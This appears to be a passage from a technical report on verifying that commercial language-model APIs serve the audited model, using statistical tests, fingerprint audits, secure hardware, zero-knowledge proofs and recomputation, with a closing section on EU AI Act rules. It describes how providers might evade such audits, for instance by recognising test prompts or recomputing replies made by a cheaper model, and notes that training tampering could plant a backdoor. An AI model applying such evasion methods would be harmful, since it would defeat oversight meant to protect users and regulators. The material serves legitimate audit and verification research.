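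A long conversation can also make a test reject the genuine model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared reference replies from fresh conversations with the same model's replies late in long ones. For each of the nine models tested, Model Equality Testing rejected the genuine model in 55 to 100% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B returned 3 in 94% of cases in fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of cases in long ones.

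The auditor therefore has to test a looser claim, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis: that the audited model would produce such replies in at least one permitted configuration. The auditor can run the audited model in every configuration on the list and set the threshold high enough that none of them exceeds it more than 5% of the time. Adding a configuration can raise this threshold but never lower it, so with a longer list the auditor wrongly flags fewer honest providers but usually catches fewer dishonest ones.

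### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to keep more statistical power when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Occasional substitution produces a few replies that stand out from the rest, whereas a change of settings shifts all the replies a little. The auditor needs the audited model's weights, but only one text reply per prompt from the API.

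The auditor first scores how surprising each reply is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the audited model gives it. From each token's surprise, the auditor subtracts the model's average surprise at that position, then adds up the differences over the reply and divides the sum by its standard deviation. A typical reply scores around 0. Suppose the model chooses between a common word and a rare word at each of 25 positions, and picks the rare one 10% of the time. It writes 2.5 rare words per reply on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a reply with eight rare words scores (8 − 2.5)/1.5 = 3.7.

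Next, the auditor looks for the temperature that makes the scores of all the replies add up to roughly 0. If the provider runs the model at a temperature of about 1.27, the rare word appears 15% of the time. At that temperature, the reply with eight rare words scores only 2.4. Mei and colleagues found that other settings, such as penalties, also shift the whole batch, and that the fitted temperature absorbs much of this shift.

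Finally, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor runs the audited model in 16 to 19 permitted configurations and takes the highest count that any of them reaches in 95% of simulated audits. For 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8. Without the temperature step, the threshold had to cover every permitted temperature, and the test's power fell to zero in three of four settings.

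Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they took to be honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. They used short replies at a fixed temperature and longer ones with each provider's own defaults. The table gives the test's power when 10% of replies came from a substitute, which was the previous release for Qwen and a cheaper sibling for Gemma:

| Claimed model | Longest reply | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
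|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody outside the providers knows for certain that the endpoints served the models as advertised. Mei and colleagues relied on the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. Across 16 settings, including those with other substitutes, the median power with 200 requests was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

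When the replies were long and the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B served on its developer's own platform, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests went to the substitute. When another company served the same model, the test caught it at least 98% of the time if a quarter of at least 200 requests went to it. Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, is the substitute most similar to the model that customers pay for, and an auditor can't know whose copy a provider would use. A pass therefore doesn't rule out this substitution.

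#### Two earlier tests under the same calibration

Mei and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing and the 2025 rank-based uniformity test with the same list of permitted configurations. With 200 requests and short replies, neither test had any power against 10% substitution. Model Equality Testing received only two replies per prompt in this comparison, but it also had no power in a separate check on Qwen that used the original ten replies per prompt and tried two substitutes at rates of up to 25%.

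This does not contradict the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues found, because in their simulations every reply came from the altered model and the threshold had to allow for only one reference configuration. Their figure therefore can't be applied to a market where settings vary and substitution may be partial. The comparison also comes from the designers of the rival test, who had to adapt both older methods.

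#### Who decides what is on the list

The test's verdict depends heavily on which configurations are on the list. When Mei and colleagues removed the five with penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. They had found earlier that this endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. Another company openly adds its own system prompt, which was not on the list, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

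The list also included copies of the model with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test tolerates these by design. However, some of Kaya's 4-bit copies handled harmful requests differently from their originals. A regulator could take 4-bit copies off the list, but that would help only if the test could detect them. On endpoints that serve 4-bit weights, API-TAIL raised an alarm in at most 1.3% of audits with short replies and in 0 to 53% of audits with long ones. Several of these endpoints also ignored the temperature setting, so it is unclear how many alarms quantization caused.

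### Other ways to test an API

The rank-based uniformity test needs the audited weights too. For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the API and generates 100 with the audited model, then scores them all and notes where the API's reply ranks. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. Testing 200 prompts takes only 200 API calls but requires 20,000 local replies.

Cai and colleagues conclude that tests using log probabilities offer stronger guarantees than tests using only text. But these tests rely on the provider's honesty, and APIs often return log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When Mei and colleagues restricted their scoring to the top 20, the test's power on long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%, because much of the evidence lay in tokens to which the audited model assigns very low probability.

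Change detection compares a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour and needs no copy of the audited model. In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues published one method that tracks log probabilities and another designed to use few tokens. A change detector can't show whether the service ran the audited model to begin with. Evaluators could address this by recording the baseline during the evaluation, through the API that customers use.

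#### Knowledge-boundary fingerprints

Fang and colleagues compare models by their answers to questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, while the same model gives a different answer each time to questions about the most obscure ones. The test uses questions in between, which a model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. The answers don't need to be correct, because the test only checks whether the two services agree.

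The auditor asks the official API to propose such facts and keeps those for which the answer stays the same when the prompt and temperature change. A second round measures how often the official API disagrees with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on three of 224 questions (1.3%), which gives a 99% upper confidence bound of about 4.4% on the rate of disagreement. A service fails if its answers differ from the official ones more often than this bound can plausibly explain. The threshold here is 16 differing answers, the smallest number that a true rate of 4.4% would reach or exceed less than 5% of the time.

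In a pool of 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 retests of genuine endpoints or in the 30 trials with varied settings. But it flagged none of nine endpoints that served the right model in quantized form, though a question-by-question comparison did distinguish four of them from the full-precision reference. The fingerprints also go out of date. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints after 179 days, GLM-5's answers differed from its earlier ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

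#### References with the same history

Tian avoids false alarms in long conversations by giving the reference, the official API, the same conversation. At each turn the auditor wants to check, they send everything written so far to the API four times and rank the service's reply among the four answers. A genuine reply ranks last by chance one time in five, so the test combines results from several turns.

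The test's false-alarm rate was 5.6% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. After four audited turns, it detected 81% of the sessions in which a cheaper model had replaced the original partway through. The auditor has to collect the references at nearly the same time as the replies. In an earlier run, when the two were collected two to four days apart, the test rejected three of 24 honest sessions.

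The table compares the five tests that have published error rates. The studies used different models and substitutes, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost of an audit | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from both models | Under $1 (2024) | 1 of 16 with equal settings, 29 of 30 with varied ones | All 60 full substitutions; 0% against 10% substitution if the threshold covers the permitted configurations |
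| Rank-based uniformity test | Audited weights | 100 local replies per prompt | At most 0.3% | 0% against 10% substitution |
| API-TAIL | Audited weights | Under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes of computing | At most 6.9% | 0–100% against 10% substitution, median 99% |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprints | Official API | Up to $0.67 after set-up | 0 of 30 with varied settings | All 60 full substitutions; 95% if the substitute answers 15–55% of requests, depending on the models |
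| Ranking with the same history | Official API at the time of the audit | $0.12–0.45 for four turns | 5.6% | 81% |

A provider who recognises any of these tests can behave differently while it runs.

### What recent audits of commercial services found

Some companies sell access to proprietary models without the developer's involvement, often to customers in countries the developer doesn't serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026). They identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the services, testing eight models on each.

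The study's main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of queries and looks for the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. On one service, the model advertised as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

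The reliability of the 45.83% figure depends on LLMmap's false-alarm rate. LLMmap identified all eight official endpoints correctly. On test endpoints that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 4.7% and 18.7% for Model Equality Testing. But when Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 genuine endpoints with different models, it flagged five. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 endpoints would have failed even if every service had been honest.

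Individual results are also hard to reconcile. On two services, LLMmap matched the model offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small would be unlikely to come so close. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so the served model may have been one that the database lacks.

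A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on medical licensing questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut or switched off the model's reasoning. Under one jailbreak attack, answers from these services scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for the official API, so a safety evaluation through one of them would have understated the official model's risk.

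#### Relays in 2026

Fang and colleagues used their knowledge test on eleven relays, companies that forward customers' requests to a model running elsewhere. Across all eleven, 12 of 42 endpoints were inconsistent with the official API, including 7 of 28 at the six relays with detailed results. Ten of the 12 inconsistent endpoints advertised Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. Seven relays sold these models at both a low and a higher price. For Opus, five of the seven failed the test at the low price and one failed at the higher price.

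The newest audit tests whether customers get the amount of reasoning they request. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, published in November, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) send a relay the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The relay is certified only if the higher-effort requests get the better answer clearly more often. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, as equivalence tests for generic medicines do.

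The auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The rule works like a series of bets on the paid answer, starting with one unit of money. If the relay treats both requests alike, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Seven wins in a row are enough to reach 20 units. The auditor doesn't need the official API or the relay's reported token counts.

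Across seven relays, 69 of 89 audits ended with a certificate, and six of the relays failed at least one audit. Nine failures looked like downgrades, with both answers as poor as one would expect from low effort. In the other 11, both answers were as good as one would expect from high effort, so customers can end up paying for reasoning they did not request. Audits of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ended with a certificate on two relays, but another relay appeared to downgrade the model and a different one appeared to upgrade it.

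A missing certificate is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a certificate is of honesty. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference in accuracy between high and low effort varied from 0.07 to 0.26 over four dates on a connection known to be honest, so even an honest relay could fail the test on some days. In a controlled trial, however, all the honest services earned certificates, as did 3.7% of those that had secretly lowered the effort. The method was unsuitable for seven of the 27 models that Zhang, Zhang and Liu tried, including GPT-6 Astra, which solved the same puzzles at low effort as at high effort.

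### A different model, a changed model or different settings

When a test flags a service, the provider may be running a different model, the audited model with changed weights, or the audited weights with different settings. These cases have different consequences for a regulator, though reports on these audits often don't distinguish them. If the model is different, none of the audit's findings apply. If the weights have changed, some findings may still hold, but someone has to check which. If only the settings differ, the provider can usually restore the audited behaviour by changing them back.

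The evidence that a relay is serving a different model is strongest when its answers often differ from the official API's. On one relay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from the official API on 43.8% of the knowledge questions. In a separate experiment on four models, Fang and colleagues found that other models disagreed with a reference on roughly 21 to 56% of such questions, so this relay's result is about what complete substitution would produce. Another relay's 13.4% mismatch is too high to be chance, but partial substitution or an unusual system prompt could explain it.

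Changes to the weights are the hardest of the three to confirm from outside. The knowledge test flagged none of the quantized endpoints, and text classifiers did no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing can detect quantization and fine-tuning in some models, but it also reacts to a new system prompt, so an auditor can't tell from an alarm which of these happened. This is a serious gap for safety audits, because brief fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

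An auditor can choose how sensitive the test is to changes in a model's settings. Tian ran the same ranking test with two scores. The first came from a classifier trained to recognise models by their style. With this score, the test rejected at most 14% of sessions after a change of temperature, an added system prompt or a switch to 8-bit weights, compared with 5 to 7% when nothing had changed. The second score was the probability that the claimed model gave to the reply, and with it the test rejected every session in which the temperature had changed. The first score is better for checking which model is running, and the second is better for checking whether the exact configuration is in place.

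An auditor with a copy of the audited model can try to tell changed settings from changed weights by asking the provider for its settings and running the copy under them. If the copy gives the same distribution of replies as the served model, the settings are enough to explain the difference the auditor saw. If no permitted configuration reproduces the replies, the provider has changed the weights, replaced the model or left out something about its settings, and the auditor needs evidence about the weights or the computation itself to find out which.

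## Certifying the weights and the computation instead of the behaviour

If the deployed model has the same weights, code and settings as the audited one and does its arithmetic in the same order, the two are equivalent. An auditor can check this without sending any prompts, by using cryptography or secure hardware, or by repeating part of the provider's computation. This gives stronger evidence than any black-box test of replies. But it depends on the weights staying the same, and providers often have good reasons to change them.

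### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the auditors publish the hash of the audited file and an inspector computes the same hash from the deployed file, the two files match bit for bit. Computing the hash takes one pass over the file. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, though someone with a leaked copy can use it to confirm that the copy is genuine.

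A provider can prevent even that by publishing a commitment, for example by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it. A commitment must hide the contents and prevent anyone from later opening it to different contents (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A regulator can then ask the provider to open the commitment, or the provider can prove statements about the hidden weights.

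Many proof systems arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree. The provider splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only the root hash remains. To show that a block belongs to the file, the provider supplies the block and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. A 16-gigabyte model in one-kilobyte blocks has about 16 million blocks and 24 levels, so 24 hashes (768 bytes) are enough.

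The hash should cover both the weights and the configuration, including the number format, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the rule that picks each token. The parties also have to agree on an exact file format, because listing the same settings in a different order gives a different hash.

Unfortunately, a provider can hash the audited file and run another one. The auditor needs evidence about what the machine has loaded.

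### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Such a processor can report what it is running:

1. The provider loads the serving program and the weights into the protected area.
2. The hardware hashes the program, and the program hashes the weights.
3. The processor signs both hashes, together with a random number from the auditor, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.
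4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the audited model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety evaluation itself in such an environment. The developer then doesn't have to show the auditor the weights, and the auditor can keep the test data confidential. If the deployed service later reports the same hashes as the evaluation, a user can link the service to that evaluation.

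The auditor has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to attack. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependence and cites BadRAM, an attack that makes two memory addresses point to the same cell. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the manufacturer of the H100, a widely used AI chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. This exclusion is serious for an audit because the party under suspicion may own the machine and have plenty of time to open it.

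Cai and colleagues judge that secure hardware has lower performance overhead than cryptographic proofs, but it limits the provider to particular chips. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation for confidential-computing GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Even when the weights are identical, two runs can produce different text, because computers round after every addition and so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

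A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the results. The split can slightly change the total, and it depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests that the GPU is processing together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different outputs.

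The provider must therefore fix the order of the arithmetic too, or the auditor must accept some variation.

Special GPU programs can keep the order of operations the same for every batch size. Karvonen and colleagues explain that, on one type of chip with one version of the software, this removes much of the variation, and an auditor can rerun a request and check for an exact match. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that bit-exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass, which inference doesn't have. Training also uses batches of a fixed size, so these figures don't show how much keeping results stable would slow a system down while traffic varies. The performance loss can be much larger when several GPUs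 share each layer, as they often do for large models. Deterministic settings reduced communication bandwidth by 64 to 89% for transfers above 128 MB.

Integer arithmetic is another solution. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. But the provider first has to convert the model to integers, which makes it a different model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

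A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model with a given commitment produced a given answer to a given prompt. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or trust the provider or the chip manufacturer. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the software that checks the proof.

Such proofs are possible because a result is often much easier to check than to compute. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider multiplies two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and claims that the product is C. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A·(B·r) with C·r. This takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the full product by the standard method takes 69 billion. If C is wrong, the two vectors almost always differ.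 The randomised equivalence test for automata relied on the same principle. The sumcheck technique extends the idea so that the verifier needs only commitments to the matrices, not the matrices themselves. For steps that are not simple multiplication, the provider proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.

FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), has handled the largest model of any such system so far. Solberg (2026) gives its main figures in *Sable*. FlashProve proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and has to be repeated only after a very large number of proofs. One H100 then takes 223 seconds to process 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only the model's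 top choice for the first token after the prompt, so proving one token takes about nine seconds of GPU time. Each proof is about 19 megabytes.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Song gives almost the same range and specifies that it compares proving time with the time an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. With that overhead, a provider could realistically prove only a sample of its answers.

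Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies from smaller models, including the random choice of each token and where the reply stops. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,096 tokens, a proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them, so the system suits open-weight models.

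(Older estimates make these proofs look far more expensive than they are. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need weeks for a reply of 2,000 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues repeat the figure. The calculation multiplies 803 seconds by the number of tokens. But in Solberg's comparison, those 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, so such a reply would take minutes.)

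#### Which model the proof is about

Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model. In Solberg's tests, the integer Qwen model's top token differed from the 16-bit original's at 13.7% of positions in Wikipedia text. For two common 8-bit versions, the figures were 4.5% and 6.1%. FlashProve's integer model differed from its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

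If auditors tested the 16-bit model, a flawless proof about the integer model doesn't show that customers are getting what the auditors tested. For that, the auditors would have to evaluate the integer model and the provider would have to serve it. Song objects that production services run on floating-point arithmetic. When the service's answer differs from the integer model's, even an honest provider can't prove the answer it served.

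Song's FlashProve-Next would instead prove that the floating-point computation stayed within a rounding tolerance, checking only a random sample of its steps. If at least half of the computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss the errors with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which leaves a margin even if the provider retries an enormous number of times. But the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation and would also let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073. The largest full proof for which Song reports a time was for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

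Some checks take much less computation than a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM takes 388 seconds. However, the verifier sees the weights and values on the path. If a provider swaps the whole model, almost any path would contain errors for this kind of check to find, but the check would usually miss an edit to a few neurons.

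### Recomputing a sample of responses

An auditor who has the audited weights can run them on some of the deployed model's replies. This takes less compute than generating the replies did, because a model has to write one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues describe the single pass as often three to five times as efficient. It is harder to decide how large a difference between the deployed model's replies and the audited model's predictions rounding can explain.

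Ong and colleagues compare values from inside the model. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the final layer, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes these numbers. Computers store a number in two parts, an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much.

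Ong and colleagues chose these limits by experiment. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply caused at least 67, and a different model caused more than 120. The gap from honest runs is narrow for 8-bit arithmetic, and the researchers expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

A provider can get around this method by generating the reply with a cheaper model, then running the audited model over the finished text and recording the correct numbers. The numbers don't show which model generated the reply, only that the audited model processed it.

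Karvonen and colleagues close the loophole by checking the random choice of each token. Many serving programs add a random number to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same random seed can reproduce these numbers. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.31 for "yes", 5.29 for "no" and 2.10 for "maybe". Rounding could easily explain why the deployed model wrote "no", which is only 0.02 below the top total, but it is very unlikely to explain "maybe", which is 3.21 below. The test averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs on hardware the auditor accepts.

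With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, so a provider has little room to cheat. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, to the number format of the model's short-term memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method requires no extra computation from the provider. The customer or auditor should choose the seed, because a provider who chooses it can try many seeds and keep the reply it likes best.

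The tolerance brings back the problem of permitted configurations. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one legitimate software package produced gaps about as large as those from the change of number format. A tolerance wide enough to accept that package would also have accepted the change, so Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main calibration. Even without it, the main version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the calibration covered several kinds of hardware.

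The table sets the methods side by side, with the overhead at the largest model for which the works above give one.

| Method | What a pass establishes | What the auditor must trust | What others learn | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | The hash function, and that the hashed file is the one in use | Enough to recognise a leaked copy | One pass over the file |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded this program and these weights | The manufacturer, its firmware and the chip's physical security | Hashes only | Lower than for cryptographic proofs |
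| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The committed integer model chose this token | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | Nothing about the weights beyond the statement | 70–95 times, at 400.7 billion parameters |
| Recomputing internal values (TOPLOC) | The audited weights processed this text, within a tolerance | The auditor's copy and calibration | The auditor needs the weights, prompt and reply | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token, at 13 billion parameters |
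| Recomputing token choices (DiFR) | The audited weights and the seed lead to this text, within a tolerance | The auditor's copy and calibration | The auditor needs the weights, prompt, reply and seed | None for the provider and one pass for the auditor, at 30 billion parameters |

An auditor can recompute replies to real traffic, so the provider can't evade the check by recognising test prompts. Suppose 5% of replies are bad and the provider has to store every reply before learning which ones the auditor will check. Then 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one bad reply. But nobody outside the company can recompute a closed model's replies without a copy of the weights.

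### When the weights are meant to change

Changing one bit of a file changes about half of the bits in its hash, so the new hash doesn't show whether the provider altered one weight or replaced the model. An honest quantized or fine-tuned copy therefore fails a hash check just as a fraudulent substitute does. Zero-knowledge proofs don't help either, because each proof refers to one particular commitment. Recomputation tolerates small differences to allow for rounding noise, but Karvonen and colleagues treat a 4-bit copy as a violation that the test should catch.

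A Merkle tree gives slightly more information than a single hash. If a patch alters only the last layer, the hashes for all the other layers still match, so the auditor knows the change is in the last layer. As an earlier example showed, a small enough change there has a provably limited effect on every prompt. A provider could in principle give an approximate certificate of behaviour by proving that the patch is that small, using a zero-knowledge proof that reveals no weights.

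### Certifying the recipe

The remaining option is for the provider to prove how it made the deployed weights. It publishes commitments to the audited weights and to the deployed weights, along with a description of a procedure, then proves that applying the procedure to the audited weights produces the deployed ones.

Simple quantization is the easiest case. Suppose the procedure divides each weight by 0.1 and rounds to the nearest whole number, so that 0.237 becomes 2, which stands for 0.2. The provider has to prove that every stored number is within half a step of the original, which takes one small check per weight. If the weights are public, no proof is necessary, because anyone can repeat the procedure and compare hashes. Sable, for example, uses a deterministic program to convert the public 16-bit Qwen model to integers. Anyone can rerun the program and recompute the root of the Merkle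 tree, and each proof ties a reply to that root, and so to the original weights.

The procedure must leave the provider no choices. Many quantization methods set their rounding steps by running the model on sample text, so the description has to fix the text, the software version and any random seed. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in how they handle harmful requests, so a provider who could vary these settings could make many valid copies and release the one that refuses least often.

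Fine-tuning is much harder to certify, because each training step involves a forward pass through the model, a backward pass and an update to the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, the first system to prove LoRA fine-tuning, needs about 250 seconds for one step on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove, even though LoRA needs less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters and answers a challenge about 512 tokens in 131 seconds or less. Committing to a model takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest.

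Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only a sample of the steps in the original training of very large models. The developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the architecture before training, and publish hashes of intermediate results during it. Auditors would record hashes of the traffic between machines and ask for proofs of particular steps. The estimated cost for a model with 405 billion parameters is about 2 to 10% of the training budget. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers think a working prototype would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

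Sampling is also better at catching some kinds of cheating than others. Tampering with 100 steps out of a million might be enough to plant a backdoor, and 300 random checks would miss all 100 of them 97% of the time.

A complete certificate would prove that the audited weights achieved certain evaluation results, that the declared procedure turned those weights into the deployed ones, and that the deployed weights produced the reply the user received. These three proofs must refer to the same commitments. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found no complete pipeline of this sort and called for proof systems that connect to one another efficiently.

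#### Origin is not behaviour

A proof of the recipe establishes where the deployed weights came from, but not that they behave like the audited ones. Anyone can repeat the procedure that turns the public Qwen model into Sable's integer model, yet the two models prefer different tokens at about one position in seven. The integer model scored 1.4 points lower on a broad knowledge test and 0.6 points lower on school maths, and neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Likewise, a developer could prove that a model's only further training was on maths problems, and the model might still refuse less often than before.

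A proof of training shows even less if the developer commits to the training data without revealing them. It shows that the developer used those data, but not what they contain.

The certificate is still useful for ruling out undeclared changes. An auditor who knows that a copy went through a specific rounding procedure and nothing else can focus on the known effects of rounding. The certificate also identifies the file to test. Once someone has evaluated the quantized model, it becomes an audited model with its own hash, and the identity methods work again until the next change.

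### Prompts, filters and routing

The weights are only part of a service. A hash of the weights can't distinguish Claude Fable from Claude Mythos, for example, because only their safeguards differ. Adding a hidden system prompt or raising the temperature also leaves the weights unchanged.

Some methods check more than the weights. Recomputation covers the system prompt if the auditor knows what it should be, which is how Ong and colleagues caught the instruction about tacos. Song includes hidden prompts, templates and the rule for choosing tokens in the commitment, so a provider can prove, without publishing them, that they have not changed. But Song's first version leaves out separate classifiers that screen requests and models that summarise another model's reasoning, each of which would need its own commitment and proofs. No proof about a model can show that the web pages or databases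 it consulted were accurate.

Attestation can show that a server runs the audited model, but the provider may send a given request to another server. To rule this out, the protected program has to sign each reply, or each reply needs its own proof. The user also needs to know that the reply is complete. Sable's proofs cover the rule that decides when a reply stops, but according to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid.

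## What the rules require when an evaluated model is changed

A provider may be able to prove which weights it runs and how it made them, but whether it can still rely on an old evaluation is a legal question. The rules in force in December 2026 seldom settle this directly. Under most of them, the provider must judge whether a change is big enough to matter. Depending on the rule, a big change can mean a different file, a lot of extra training, a new purpose or a change in behaviour.

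### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, where a system is the whole product, including any model inside it. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including CV sorting, the provider does this assessment itself.

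CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out what happens when someone changes the system after it goes on the market. Under Article 3(23), the change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it does at least one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements
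- it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system

The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Whoever made the modification becomes the provider of the new system and must carry out the assessment. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires the new assessment even if the current user keeps using the system.

The Act is less clear about how much evidence of an effect is necessary. Under its definition, a change has to affect compliance, but Recital 128 in the preamble calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Under the recital's stricter wording, a provider would need a new assessment before knowing whether the change had done any harm.

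CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to decide on promotions and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. Retraining on the past year's applications may shift the tool's accuracy for some demographic groups. Lowering the shortlist cut-off can change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor may also replace the language model inside the tool with a newer one. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

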